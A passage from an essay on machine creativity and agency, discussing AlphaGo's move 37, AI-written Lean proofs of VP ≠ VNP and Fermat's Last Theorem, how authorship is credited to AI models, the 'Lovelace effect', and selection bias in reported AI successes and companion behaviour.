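An argument that nobody foresaw can be entirely open to inspection once it exists. Commentators had to wait about a hundred moves to see the purpose of AlphaGo's move 37, whereas a proof includes the reasons for its conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof written for people skips many obvious steps, while a Lean proof must include them all. Anthropic's paper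 on VP ≠ VNP has about 70 pages and its Lean version about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers have accepted the Lean version.

Explaining why a theorem is true is different from explaining how someone thought of the proof. The Lovelace Test depends on whether a system's designers can explain how it produced its output. Anthropic's engineers might follow all 73,000 lines of the proof and still be unable to say why their model tried this argument rather than another. Mathematicians are often equally unable to say why a colleague tried a particular argument.

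Another Anthropic project involved much less that was new. In August 2026 the company had its model Claude write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, and knew a good deal about what a proof would have to contain. A team of Claude agents worked on it for eleven days and proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. Anthropic says that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. The speed surprised people, who had expected the job to take years. But if long, organised work towards a goal is a sign of agency, this project is about as good an example as the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

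Mathematicians and AI companies have described the systems' part in such work in different ways. Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP names Claude as its only author, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a statement that an internal Claude model "discovered" the result. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), a paper in a neighbouring field, credits an OpenAI model with the main ideas and the core proof of one result, which it describes as "due to GPT-5.6-Sol". Its human author then reworked the definitions and proofs with help from Claude, verified everything, and takes full responsibility for the paper.

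In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, an article about a geometry problem called the unit distance problem, University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without becoming overwhelmed. According to the article, the OpenAI model's mathematical tools were not new. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that when Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who also works for Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false, he playfully thanked his "other close friend Fable", an Anthropic model, for working during the World Cup final.

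An employee's joke is weak evidence of what he thinks the model is. The note in the associativity paper is better evidence, because its author had to say exactly who did what. The author credits the model with the ideas that came from it and doesn't mention whether they were surprising.

### The Lovelace effect

Naming a model as the only author of a paper also affects how readers see it. In *The Lovelace Effect*, Natale and Henrickson use the title phrase for situations in which users perceive a computer system's behaviour as original and creative. While the Lovelace objection is about what computers can do, the effect is about how people respond to them, which depends on how a system is presented as well as on how it works. Presentation includes how the machine and its interface look, where people meet it, and how someone stages the encounter.

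One of Natale and Henrickson's examples is the Mechanical Turk of 1770, a life-sized figure in a turban and robe that played chess against members of the public. A chess master hid inside and controlled it. Natale and Henrickson think the costume made the figure seem both human and non-human, which allowed viewers to believe it was playing by itself.

The match in Seoul was also well staged, with a famous opponent, a prize of $1 million and more than 200 million viewers. AlphaGo may have played equally strange moves in training, when there was no audience. Similarly, if Anthropic's paper had listed ten employees as authors and mentioned Claude in a note on methods, the mathematics would have been the same, but many readers would probably have given the model less credit.

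Natale and Henrickson point out that Lovelace was concerned about how people would see the Analytical Engine. Just before the remark that Turing made famous, she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She thought people tend to overrate what they find remarkable, then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. If she was right, someone who has just learned how a machine works may judge it as poorly as the amazed spectator does.

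The Lovelace effect helps to explain why people credit machines with creativity, but we can't use it to judge when they are right. Audiences were impressed by both AlphaGo and the Turk, even though the Turk had a man hidden inside. Natale and Henrickson want researchers to pay less attention to what computers can do and more to what users perceive, but nobody could have discovered the man by studying the Turk's audience.

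They also say that few people now deny that software can go beyond its programmers' agency, partly because programmers often cannot anticipate or understand its output. That reason is too weak by itself, since programmers also cannot anticipate the order in which an iPod shuffles songs.

### Which cases people hear about

AlphaGo made several hundred moves against Lee Sedol in Seoul. According to Google DeepMind, players of all levels have studied its move 37 and Lee's move 78 ever since. Few people discuss the moves that everyone expected, although AlphaGo needed those to win as well. Reports of mathematical results are also selective, because a company that announces a proof has little reason to list the conjectures on which its model made no progress.

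The same problem affects the story of the school. Suppose a companion wakes ten times a day and each time picks one of 500 stored remarks at random to look into. Five of the remarks matter deeply to its user. Over five months it will wake about 1,500 times and pick one of those five about 15 times. The user may remember these occasions for years and describe one to an interviewer who asks what has moved or surprised her. She will probably forget the other 1,485 or so. A companion that was really trying to find out what mattered to her should pick those five more often than chance would, but we can't tell from a single search whether it does.

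Some companions already keep useful records. Pulse saves a note even when the model chooses to rest. Another companion that Feng and colleagues examined, dylan-heartbeat, writes diary entries about the times it decided not to message its user. With a complete log of this kind, researchers could count how often a companion returned to the things its user cared about, and compare that with how often a random choice would.
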